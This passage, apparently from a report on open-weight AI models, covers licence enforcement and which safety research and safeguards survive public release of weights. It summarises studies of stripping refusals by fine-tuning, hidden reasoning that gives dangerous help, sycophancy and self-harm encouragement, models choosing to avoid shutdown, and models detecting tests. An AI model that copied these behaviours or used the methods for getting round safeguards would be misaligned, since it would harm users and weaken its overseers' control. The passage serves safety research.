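As InfoQ (2024) explains, OSI's definition doesn't prescribe a legal mechanism for opening up weights and data, because the law on copyright in them is still developing. In its 2023 takedown notices, Meta asserted a copyright, but no court examined the claim. In the Llama 4 licence, Meta grants permission under its "intellectual property or other rights", a phrase that doesn't specify what those rights are. Anyone who put weights under the GPL would face the same uncertainty, since copyleft depends on copyright.

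Contract law offers an alternative, because two parties can agree on terms for something that no copyright covers. A person who clicks "I Accept" on Meta's page has probably made such an agreement. But a contract normally binds only the people who made it, so if that person breaks it by posting the weights elsewhere, a stranger who downloads them has made no agreement with Meta. Under the licence, using the model also counts as acceptance, but American courts usually ask whether a user had fair notice of such terms, and someone who receives a renamed file may have had none. A court may also reject a contract claim that only repeats what copyright law already governs.

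The remedies are weak as well. In a contract case, courts normally award the money that the other side has lost, and Meta loses little when someone misuses a model it gives away. Takedown notices like those of 2023 depend on copyright, so Meta could not rely on them if copyright didn't cover the weights. Meta can terminate the licence, after which the user must delete the model, but it can't check that the user has done so. BigScience made BLOOM's copyright licence irrevocable, so it would have to argue that a misuser never met the licence's conditions. The threat of losing a licence also adds little deterrence against fraud, which is already a crime punishable by prison.

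In a case that Reuters reported in November 2024, the early steps of finding the misuse and the people behind it were easy, because Chinese researchers had published a paper about their work under their own names. The paper described ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work that they had made by fine-tuning an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's People's Liberation Army.

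Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. It also played down the importance of a single, outdated model. Meta could do little else, because the researchers already had the weights and an American court order would have had little effect on a Chinese military institute.

A few days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies and their contractors for national security work. Its Llama 4 policy of April 2025 still included the general ban on military use. The ban is therefore partly a choice about which armed forces may use the model. It did not stop researchers working for a military that Meta had not approved from using it.

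### Restrictions that disappear downstream

People may break a licence unknowingly because someone earlier in the chain of fine-tuned models left out its restrictions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, compares the licences of fine-tuned models with those of the models they came from. Where the two differ, the change is usually from a commercial licence to a permissive or copyleft one. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids a list of uses, but fine-tuned versions released under a different licence most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't forbid any uses.

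A fine-tuned model contains the original's weights in altered form, so the person who uploads it has no authority to drop Google's terms. Those terms may still apply, but a company that trusts the licence label won't know about them. The study concludes that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models into the software that uses them. They took about 9,100 popular models from Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python files that mention them. They analysed the structure of the code to confirm that each program runs the model and doesn't just name it in a comment. This left about 136,000 projects using 7,000 models. They extracted the licences in each project with a scanner and checked them against the model's licence using a table of compatible and incompatible pairs.

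Jewitt and colleagues found a licence conflict in 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project for which they could classify both licences. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, a type that often restricts use, while the project had a permissive one. They also measured how often a project had the same type of licence as the model it used.

| Type of licence on the model | Projects with the same type |
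|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Machine-learning | 0.4% |

The one-third figure depends on the compatibility table used, so it doesn't show that a third of these links break a licence. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's table instead of their own, the conflict rate fell to 3.2%. They attribute the difference to the Commission's table leaving out a common requirement in machine-learning licences, that anyone who builds on the model must pass on the original terms.

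But a project on GitHub often contains only code, which downloads the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it. The programmer can put that code under MIT without claiming anything about the weights, and users still get the weights from a page that states the original licence. The 35.5% is therefore better evidence of how often someone who reads only the project's licence would miss the model's terms. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels on Hugging Face and scanner errors also affect the count. They estimate that programmers could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence, which suggests that most of the conflicts came from carelessness rather than deliberate disregard for the terms.

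### Companies and hosts

Supporters of use restrictions don't expect them to stop determined criminals. Responsible AI Licenses describes such a licence as part of a larger system that includes model cards and ethical charters. A published list of forbidden uses also sets a norm that an employer or a website can cite when refusing a request.

Companies have more reason than fraudsters to comply, because a court can reach their assets and an employee or a rival may report them. SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide*, written for the Korean phone company's developers, explains the restrictions in BLOOM's licence and advises them to consult the company's open-source office before building a service on a language model. This is one firm's guidance, but it is evidence that a large company takes the terms seriously despite their uncertain legal force. Hugging Face also removed copies of LLaMA in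 2023 at Meta's request, without a court ruling.

Hosts are even easier to find, because they advertise. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer, so most people need a host to use it. Interconnected notes that almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds the $20 million threshold, so nearly all of them will have to reach an agreement with Moonshot.

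Moonshot has used this power to earn money. A developer could use the same kind of clause for safety, by requiring hosts to screen requests and suspend users who try to misuse the model. One agreement would then cover all of a host's customers. It would not cover groups that run the model on their own servers, and hosts could switch to an equally good model with freer terms. This is still the most promising use of a licence as a safety control, because a developer can identify the hosts and a host has a business to lose.

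Lists of forbidden uses affect careful companies. But neither of the two studies of licence drift measured misuse, so they can't show how much harm the lists prevent.

### One product on two models

Suppose a small American company wants to sell an assistant that answers water utility technicians' questions about pumps and valves. The company will run the assistant on its own servers. It could fine-tune either Llama 4 Scout or OpenLLaMA, the independent retraining of LLaMA released under Apache 2.0.

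| | Fine-tuned Llama 4 Scout | Fine-tuned OpenLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Use at a water utility | The policy forbids the operation of critical infrastructure | No restriction |
| What customers do with it | The company must not let them break the policy, and must tell them of known dangers | No rule |
| Credit | Display "Built with Llama" on the website, in the product or in its documentation | None while the model stays on the company's servers |
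| Name of the fine-tuned model | Must begin with "Llama" | The company's choice |
| Giving the utility a copy of the weights | Include Meta's licence and notice | Include the Apache licence and notices, and mark changed files |
| Training another model on the answers | Allowed, but a published model's name must begin with "Llama" | No rule |
| A third party sues over the company's use of the model | The company must cover Meta against the claim | No duty to cover OpenLM Research |

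Meta's terms still apply after the company fine-tunes the model. Under Meta's guidance, for example, developers may adapt Llama to more languages only if they comply with the licence and the policy. The ban on critical infrastructure could end the project. It appears in a list of activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, and it is unclear whether answering a technician's question counts as operating the plant. A cautious company would have to pay a lawyer for an opinion or ask Meta for permission.

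None of these terms apply if the company chooses OpenLLaMA, because Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu trained its weights from scratch. The company should still use LitGPT or similar software instead of Meta's GPL-licensed code in anything it distributes. Negligence and product safety law applies to either version of the assistant. The Apache licence covers only the rights that OpenLM Research holds, so it wouldn't protect the company from a claim by an author whose book was in Books3, which was probably part of OpenLLaMA's training data.

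OpenLLaMA would also give the company a much weaker model. It was trained on 1 trillion tokens, compared with about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. In 2023 a business often had to choose between a good model and a permissive licence, but by late 2026 Meta offered Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. A careful company might therefore give up on Llama 4 because of its policy, but it could still build the same assistant for the water utility with Muse Glimmer.

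## What researchers can study only in open models

How much of a model's release a safety researcher needs depends on the question. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can measure how often it gives harmful answers. But a researcher needs the weights to see what happens inside the model when it gives such answers, and the training data to find the text behind the behaviour.

| Access | Safety questions a researcher can answer | Models that allow it |
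|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | How often does the model give harmful or false answers? Does rewording a request change the result? | Closed, open-weight and fully open |
| Weights | What happens inside the model when it gives such an answer? Does altering that step change the answer? What does fine-tuning undo? Do other teams get the same result from the same version? | Open-weight and fully open |
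| Training data and checkpoints | Which text caused the behaviour? At what stage did it appear? Had the model already seen the test questions? | Fully open |

### Behaviour, and versions that stay the same

Testers can find serious faults in a model using prompts alone. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. After its release, outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

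Developers of closed reasoning models usually hide the written reasoning (the trace) from users, as Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. A model can give dangerous help in the trace and then refuse in its answer. A tester who sees only the answer will record a refusal, but someone running an open-weight model can read the trace as well.

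A closed model can also change between studies. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, cite a check of 85 papers from two software engineering conferences. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI's models and published supporting material. Only five of those 18 studies had published enough to be rerun, and none of the five reruns fully reproduced the original results. Open weights wouldn't have supplied the missing material, but Baltes and colleagues also blame commercial models that change while keeping the same version name, and they recommend including an open model as a baseline. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, similarly advise social scientists to start with small, open models so that others can replicate their findings.

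Even with open weights, a study's results depend on who runs the model and how. In *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) tested the factual accuracy of four open-weight models, chosen because their weights would stay fixed. The study collected its 35,880 answers through companies that host the models. One host ran a model at reduced precision, and one web address always led to the latest large Mistral model. Anyone repeating the study would have to match these details too.

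### Reading and altering activations

When a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations depend on the text, while the weights stay the same. Someone who runs the model can record the activations, or change them partway through the calculation and see how the answer changes.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used both techniques to study why chatbots sometimes stop behaving like assistants. They told three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 characters, ranging from consultants to ghosts. They collected 1,200 answers for each character and kept only those in which the model played the part. They averaged the activations over these answers to get one vector per character, then looked for the direction along which the characters differed most.

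In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the model's normal persona lay close to the reviewer and consultant end. The order of the characters along it was very similar across models, with pairwise correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues defined their Assistant Axis as the average activation for the normal persona minus the average for the characters, which gives nearly the same direction.

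To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added multiples of it to the activations while the models were writing. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim a character's identity as its own. Activations also drifted that way on their own in conversations about the model's nature or with emotionally vulnerable users. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis mitigated this. They report that this method reduced harmful answers across their tests without making the models less capable.

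Three of the five authors work at Anthropic, whose own models outsiders can't examine in this way. Because the team used open-weight models, anyone with enough hardware can check the result. For one model, Gemma 2, Google had also released the base version, so the team could compare the two versions and found that their main directions were nearly identical. These directions therefore probably formed during pretraining, but Google hasn't published the data that would show which text produced them.

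### When a behaviour appears

Checkpoints let researchers see when such changes happen during training. EleutherAI designed its Pythia models for this purpose in 2023. It published 154 checkpoints for each model and trained every size on the same text in the same order, so researchers can compare models of different sizes at the same point in training. Olmo 3 is more capable, and its checkpoints also cover the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

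*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses the Olmo 3 checkpoints to track how well a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, can tell whether a statement is true. For the 7-billion-weight model, the probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of pretraining and 0.105 after midtraining. Information about truth therefore becomes easier to extract before anyone trains the model to be a helpful assistant, though that doesn't mean the model will use this information when it answers.

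Latif and colleagues followed a behaviour instead. They gave harmful requests from two test sets, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, to twelve versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 and had a Claude model judge the answers. These are the shares of final answers it judged unsafe:

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning on example answers | 3.0% | 4.8% |
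| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after fine-tuning on example answers | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the first round of fine-tuning. Preference training (DPO) then made both models less safe. On SORRY-Bench, reinforcement learning more than reversed this loss of safety for Think but only partly reversed it for Instruct. On AILuminate, the finished Instruct model gave about twice as many unsafe answers as it had after the first round. Someone with only the finished model could measure its 9.8% rate of unsafe answers but wouldn't know that an earlier version had done better.

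The reasoning model, Think, was less safe than Instruct, but Ai2 trained the two on different data, so reasoning may not be the cause. Latif and colleagues therefore also tested Qwen3, which can reason or answer directly with the same weights. Switching reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes they tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for the three smaller models.

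A pattern in one model's checkpoints may be peculiar to that training run. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) tracked the same measure of internal representations across seven Olmo 3 checkpoints and eleven Apertus checkpoints. On average, the measure fell in Olmo and rose in Apertus.

### Which data caused it

The checkpoints show that preference training made Olmo 3 less safe, but not why. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) answered a similar question about Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2. After preference training, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 complied with some harmful requests that it refused in a plainer form. Ordinary safety tests tend to use the plainer form, so they would miss this.

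Ai2 had trained the model on 378,341 pairs of answers, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The answers came from 20 different models, and GPT-4o had graded them. To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri took the version of the model from just before preference training. They recorded its activations on harmful and harmless answers to 150 prompts and averaged the differences into one vector, $v_b$, which represents the bad behaviour. For each training pair $d$ they calculated a similar vector, $v_d$, by subtracting the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. They then scored the pair by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

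$$\mathrm{score}(d) = \frac{v_b \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_b\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}$$

A high score means training on the pair pushes the model towards the bad behaviour. Many of the highest-scoring pairs were mislabelled, with an answer that complied with a harmful request marked as preferred over one that refused. Xiao and Aranguri confirmed that the pairs influenced the behaviour by changing the data and repeating the preference training.

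| Change to the preference data | Harmful answers on 120 test prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Removed 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 2.86% |
| Swapped the labels of 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Swapped the labels of the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 1.66% |

The rows for random pairs show that the scores picked out the right data, although swapping even random labels helped somewhat. Swapping also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by about four points, while removing pairs did not lower it. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing. The same explanation may not hold for Olmo 3, whose preference data Ai2 made differently, but anyone can now check. Xiao and Aranguri used OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive model whose developer had published both the preference data and the checkpoints.

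In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a quicker way to connect a model's answer to its training data. Their tool finds passages in the answer that also occur word for word in OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion training tokens. Scanning that much text would take far too long, so the team sorted it in advance, like the entries in a dictionary. In about 4.5 seconds, the tool looks up the longest matching passages, keeps the most distinctive and retrieves up to ten documents containing each one. When OLMo 2 solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, the tool found one step of the calculation verbatim in the model's post-training data.

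Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) illustrates this using OLMo 2's answers to moral questions. Few of the words matched the training data, and of those that did, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. The tool also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found it much worse than a rival method at tracing longer pieces of code with renamed variables.

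Rewording also hides test questions in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all its post-training data for problems equivalent to test questions, even if worded differently. They turned each text into a vector that reflects its meaning, then had a language model judge whether each question's nearest neighbours were the same problem. They found equivalents for 76% of the questions in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, two programming tests. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The data for Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test. Ai2 has since corrected this.

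To measure how much contamination raises test scores, researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the one it hadn't trained on. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, about four in 10,000 items, accuracy on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. They found no duplicates of MuSR questions in the Olmo data they searched, so the experiment shows how much contamination can raise a score, not how much it raised Olmo's.

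### Changing one ingredient and training again

Xiao and Aranguri needed to repeat only the preference training because the behaviour appeared at that stage. If a researcher suspects that the pretraining text causes a behaviour, the only direct test is to train another model with that text changed and everything else the same. Downloaded weights come from a single training run, so they can't provide this comparison. A team that has reproduced a model has the data, the code and a baseline, so it can change one thing and train again. Comparing RedPajama-INCITE with LLaMA can't isolate the effect of a single change, because the two models differ in several ways.

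In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI behaving badly. They compared models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For two others, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems, with one model given examples of good behaviour and the other examples of bad behaviour. The researchers gave each model short scenarios and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown.

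| Training text | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| With added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| With added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A fourth model, trained without most of the text about AI, fell between the ordinary model and the one trained with good examples. The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and their effect carried over to scenarios that the synthetic documents didn't cover. Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training, based on Olmo 3's published data. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made harmful choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples.

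The training text was the only planned difference between the models, so the result is good evidence that the text changed their choices. It is weaker evidence about how the models would act, because picking one of two written options is much easier than acting well over a long task. *Rewriting History* (2025), which gives a general recipe for altering pretraining data and retraining, adds that such an experiment can identify one cause without ruling out others.

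### Model size and cost

Each model in Tice and colleagues' comparison took about 20,000 hours of training on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost $40,000 at the $2 an hour Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3. A well-funded university group could afford a few such runs. But at the size of the larger Olmo 3, every variant would cost about $2.75 million, and few groups outside the large companies can pay that. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) proposes sharing the cost by putting many small experiments into one training run, after testing that they don't interfere with each other. Its method has worked on models of up to 2.7 billion weights.

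Results from models this small may not hold for the strongest ones. In Latif and colleagues' tests with reasoning switched off, the smallest Qwen3 model gave unsafe answers to 47.1% of harmful requests, compared with 18.3% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Other problems may grow with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes can more easily detect from a larger model's activations whether it is being tested. If larger models also behave differently when tested, a small model that behaves the same in tests and in use is a poor guide to them.

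This is a bigger problem for research on training data than for research on activations. Researchers can download the weights of very large models such as Kimi K3 and run them if they can afford the hardware. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. The fully open models are much smaller, with at most 70 billion weights in the comparison of base models above.

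Developers of closed models can study their own strongest models because they hold the weights, data and checkpoints. For example, Anthropic published a study in 2025 of the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme or adds two numbers. Outsiders can try the same methods on open-weight models, but they can't check the findings on Claude. They also depend on the company to publish results that reflect badly on its product.

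### Structured access to closed models

Some researchers propose studying closed models through structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers but lets selected outsiders do more than ordinary customers can. These outsiders might test a model before release or without its safeguards, read its hidden reasoning, fine-tune it, or record its activations. The developer can check who they are and withdraw access if someone misuses it.

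Structured access has already produced useful research. Several studies Casper and colleagues cite on removing safeguards by fine-tuning used services that let customers fine-tune a closed model without receiving its weights. In 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the results. In 2025 OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read GPT-5's hidden reasoning.

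Arrangements that give outsiders access to closed models have mostly allowed more thorough tests of behaviour. Few outsiders, if any, have been able to record activations in a leading closed model or search its training data. The developer decides who gets access and for how long, which is a serious weakness when the research may embarrass it. It also has a commercial reason to refuse, since the reasoning traces that help a safety researcher would also help a competitor distil the model.

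For now, structured access complements open models but can't replace them. It lets researchers study the strongest systems, while open models let them choose their own questions and let others check the answers. Developers could narrow this gap by letting outsiders search their training data without publishing all of it. According to Liu, Blanton and colleagues, OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider has its full training data, so a company could run such a search on its own servers and show only the matching passages. But those passages could include copyrighted text and personal information, which gives companies a strong reason not to offer the search.

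## Which safety controls survive when weights are public

To prevent misuse, a company that runs a model on its own servers trains it to refuse harmful requests and usually runs separate programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers. It can also monitor its customers and close the accounts of those who break its rules. If someone discovers a fault, it can patch the model for every user at once or withdraw it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the public release of the weights, because the developer has no control over the copies after that.

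The table shows what remains of each control after developers publish the weights. The last row covers leaving dangerous material out of the data, which developers do before training.

| Control | Open-weight model | Fully open model | Reproduction by a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stays in the weights until someone trains it away | The same, but users can also start from a published checkpoint that never had it | Absent unless the third party adds its own |
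| Input and output filters | The developer can publish them, but users can switch them off | The same | None carry over |
| Usage monitoring | None on private copies, though a hosting company can watch its own customers | The same | The same, and the original developer has no role |
| Account bans | Only a hosting company can impose them | The same | The same |
| Patches | Reach only the people who install the new version | The same, but outsiders can also trace a fault to the data and fix it | The original's patches don't fit the new weights |
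| Withdrawal | Ends the official download but leaves existing copies | The same, and others can train the model again | Withdrawing the original has no effect |
| Filtering of training data | Remains, because the model never learned the material | Remains, but others can retrain with the material put back | Depends on the data the third party uses |

OpenLLaMA and the RedPajama-INCITE base models, like the original LLaMA, are base models that were not trained to refuse requests, so replacing LLaMA's weights removed no safeguard from the model. The replacements did bypass Meta's control over who could have the weights, but the leak of LLaMA's weights had already defeated most of that control. Anyone who builds a chatbot on one of these models has to add refusals, filters and monitoring.

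Filters are the easiest control to remove, since the user decides which programs to run. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish screening models alongside their language models. These help a company that wants to run a safe service, but they don't stop a person who wants harmful answers. Labels on AI-generated text and images have the same problem. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a closed provider can mark everything its model produces, while someone who runs a model privately can leave the marks out.

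A model's size offers some protection. Tse and colleagues think the danger from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and skill. But one such group can publish its modified version, and others can then use it without repeating the work.

### A release that nobody can recall

OpenAI could undo its faulty GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own servers, but it could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI deleted the page, it would still have no way to reach the copies people had already downloaded.

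Patches have a similar weakness. A developer can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that it helps only if the people who built products on the old version adopt it. Many products may share the same base model, so an uncorrected flaw can cause failures in all of them. A developer can open a closed model later but can't withdraw weights once they are public.

A developer can release a model in stages and watch for problems before publishing the weights. Meta tried something similar with LLaMA by approving applicants one at a time, but the weights leaked within a week. Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to keep some control over a released model. A developer could keep some layers on its own servers and let users run the rest, but users might manage to reconstruct the missing layers, and sending data back and forth for every token slows the model down. The developer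 could instead encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has also encrypted. Existing systems for this can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but even the smallest LLaMA has hundreds of times more.

### How a model loses its refusals

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that people can remove the safeguards in open weights quickly, with little expertise or money. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models whose refusals have been deliberately removed. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

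Refusals are fragile because developers add them after the model has acquired most of its knowledge in pretraining. This later safety training mostly changes how the model responds. The knowledge is still there, and a little more training can bring it back into use.

Fine-tuning can accidentally make a model refuse less often, even when the training documents are harmless, such as a company's own manuals. A developer's own later training can have the same effect, as Latif and colleagues found with Olmo 3 Instruct. Anyone who adapts an open-weight model therefore needs to repeat the safety tests rather than rely on the developer's published results.

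*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting the release of weights leaves the underlying problem unsolved, because closed models have this weakness too. Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models, and researchers had already used OpenAI's own service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The objection is correct about refusal training, but a closed provider can still inspect the data customers upload, screen the altered model's output, and shut down the service if an attack succeeds. None of these controls apply to someone who has downloaded the weights.

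### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that a little fine-tuning cannot recover knowledge a model never learned. It focused on biology that might help someone make a weapon, and measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover topics related to biological weapons, such as virology and genetic engineering.

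The full version of their filter works in two stages:

1. A program checks each document against a list of terms that Llama 3.3 70B compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need another look, and went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter drops those that score above a threshold.

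The first stage is a simple text search, so it takes little compute. The second used an estimated 0.83% of the model's training compute. Without the second stage, the filter would remove every document with terms from the list, including a great deal of ordinary biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from unfiltered text. For the most heavily filtered model, they dropped every document the list had caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents for a shorter final training stage. For another model, they used the same filter in pretraining but added the classifier in the final stage, which reduced the share of documents removed from that stage to 4.96%.

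The full test made it hard to measure what the models knew, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% and the unfiltered model had scored only about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. The first kept only the 868 questions that other language models couldn't answer from the options alone. In the second, which had 1,076 questions, the model rated each answer separately so that it couldn't compare them.

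When the filtered models rated each answer separately, they scored no better than chance. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but still higher than models protected by circuit breaking. Developers apply this defence after training to scramble a model's internal activations when it processes a harmful topic. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

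O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology documents related to the test, for up to 10,000 steps (single adjustments of the weights), or about 305 million tokens. The main result was that the filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, though it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

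Although it has clear limits, this is the strongest published evidence here that a safeguard can survive release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats data curation as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove.

Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. Each of these fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, though they did not measure how much of a barrier it would be in practice. The researchers who made the WMDP tests and documents spent over $200,000 on them, and text that was actually dangerous might be harder to obtain.

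A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a paper's abstract and asked a question about it, and the models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so combining it with filtering gave better protection. None of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. They add that anyone who can find the right paper for the model can also read it, so the model may not help that person much. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because a model trained on the subject may be better at finding the right paper than one that wasn't, and they know of no test of this in large models.

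Filtering training data seems to work for specific facts but less well for general tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models sometimes resisted harmful prompts less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can insult someone or comply with a bad request without any precise knowledge. Filtering is difficult in cybersecurity because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

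O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the filtered subjects. This did not improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the fake documents taught the models enough about the style of the subject to guess better.

The experiment tested fairly weak base models using only multiple-choice questions. A larger model might learn the same facts from fewer documents that the filter misses, or infer them from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues list both as open questions.

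OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. The company removed hazardous biological text with a filter built for GPT-4o and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. In its tests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not reduced the biology datasets in this way. This comparison mainly tests the halving. A model that sees half the documents on a subject may still learn most of its facts, so the result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the filters removed nearly everything on the subject. The result does show that a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data means little without details.

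### What it would cost to retrain without the filter

A fully open release lets outsiders repeat the training with the dangerous text left in. O'Brien and colleagues in effect did this themselves when they published their unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones so that researchers could compare them, though they withheld the documents that the filters had removed. The risk was low because all of their models are less capable than other open models of the same size.

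By the formula given earlier, training one of these models takes

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (550 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about the size of the runs by Tice and colleagues and would cost roughly $40,000, which a small company could afford. Most individuals could not afford the $2.75 million for the larger Olmo 3, but a government or a wealthy criminal group could.

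These are the costs of training from scratch. They are upper limits because someone could instead continue training the filtered model on the missing material. In *Deep Ignorance*, 305 million tokens were too few to undo the filtering, and the original training used about 1,800 times as many. The amount needed is somewhere between the two, and the larger it is, the more protection filtering gives.

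Keeping the data and code secret would make retraining harder but wouldn't prevent it. The RedPajama team rebuilt an approximate version of LLaMA's dataset from a short description, and much of what a filter removes from training data comes from public web pages. The computing power needed for retraining is a more reliable barrier than secrecy. A fully open release does, though, save anyone retraining the model the work of finding a recipe that works.

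Retraining also makes sense only if no unfiltered model of similar ability is available. Many unfiltered models with 7 billion weights are available, so filtering another model of that size protects very little. Filtering is most valuable when a model is better than any unfiltered one people can download and too expensive for them to reproduce. Few fully open models meet these conditions, since the best are smaller than the leading open-weight models.

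### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make the finished weights harder to alter. During training, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for a harmful purpose, then adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning achieves less. Latent adversarial training applies a similar idea to the model's activations, disturbing them in ways that bring out the unwanted behaviour and training the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

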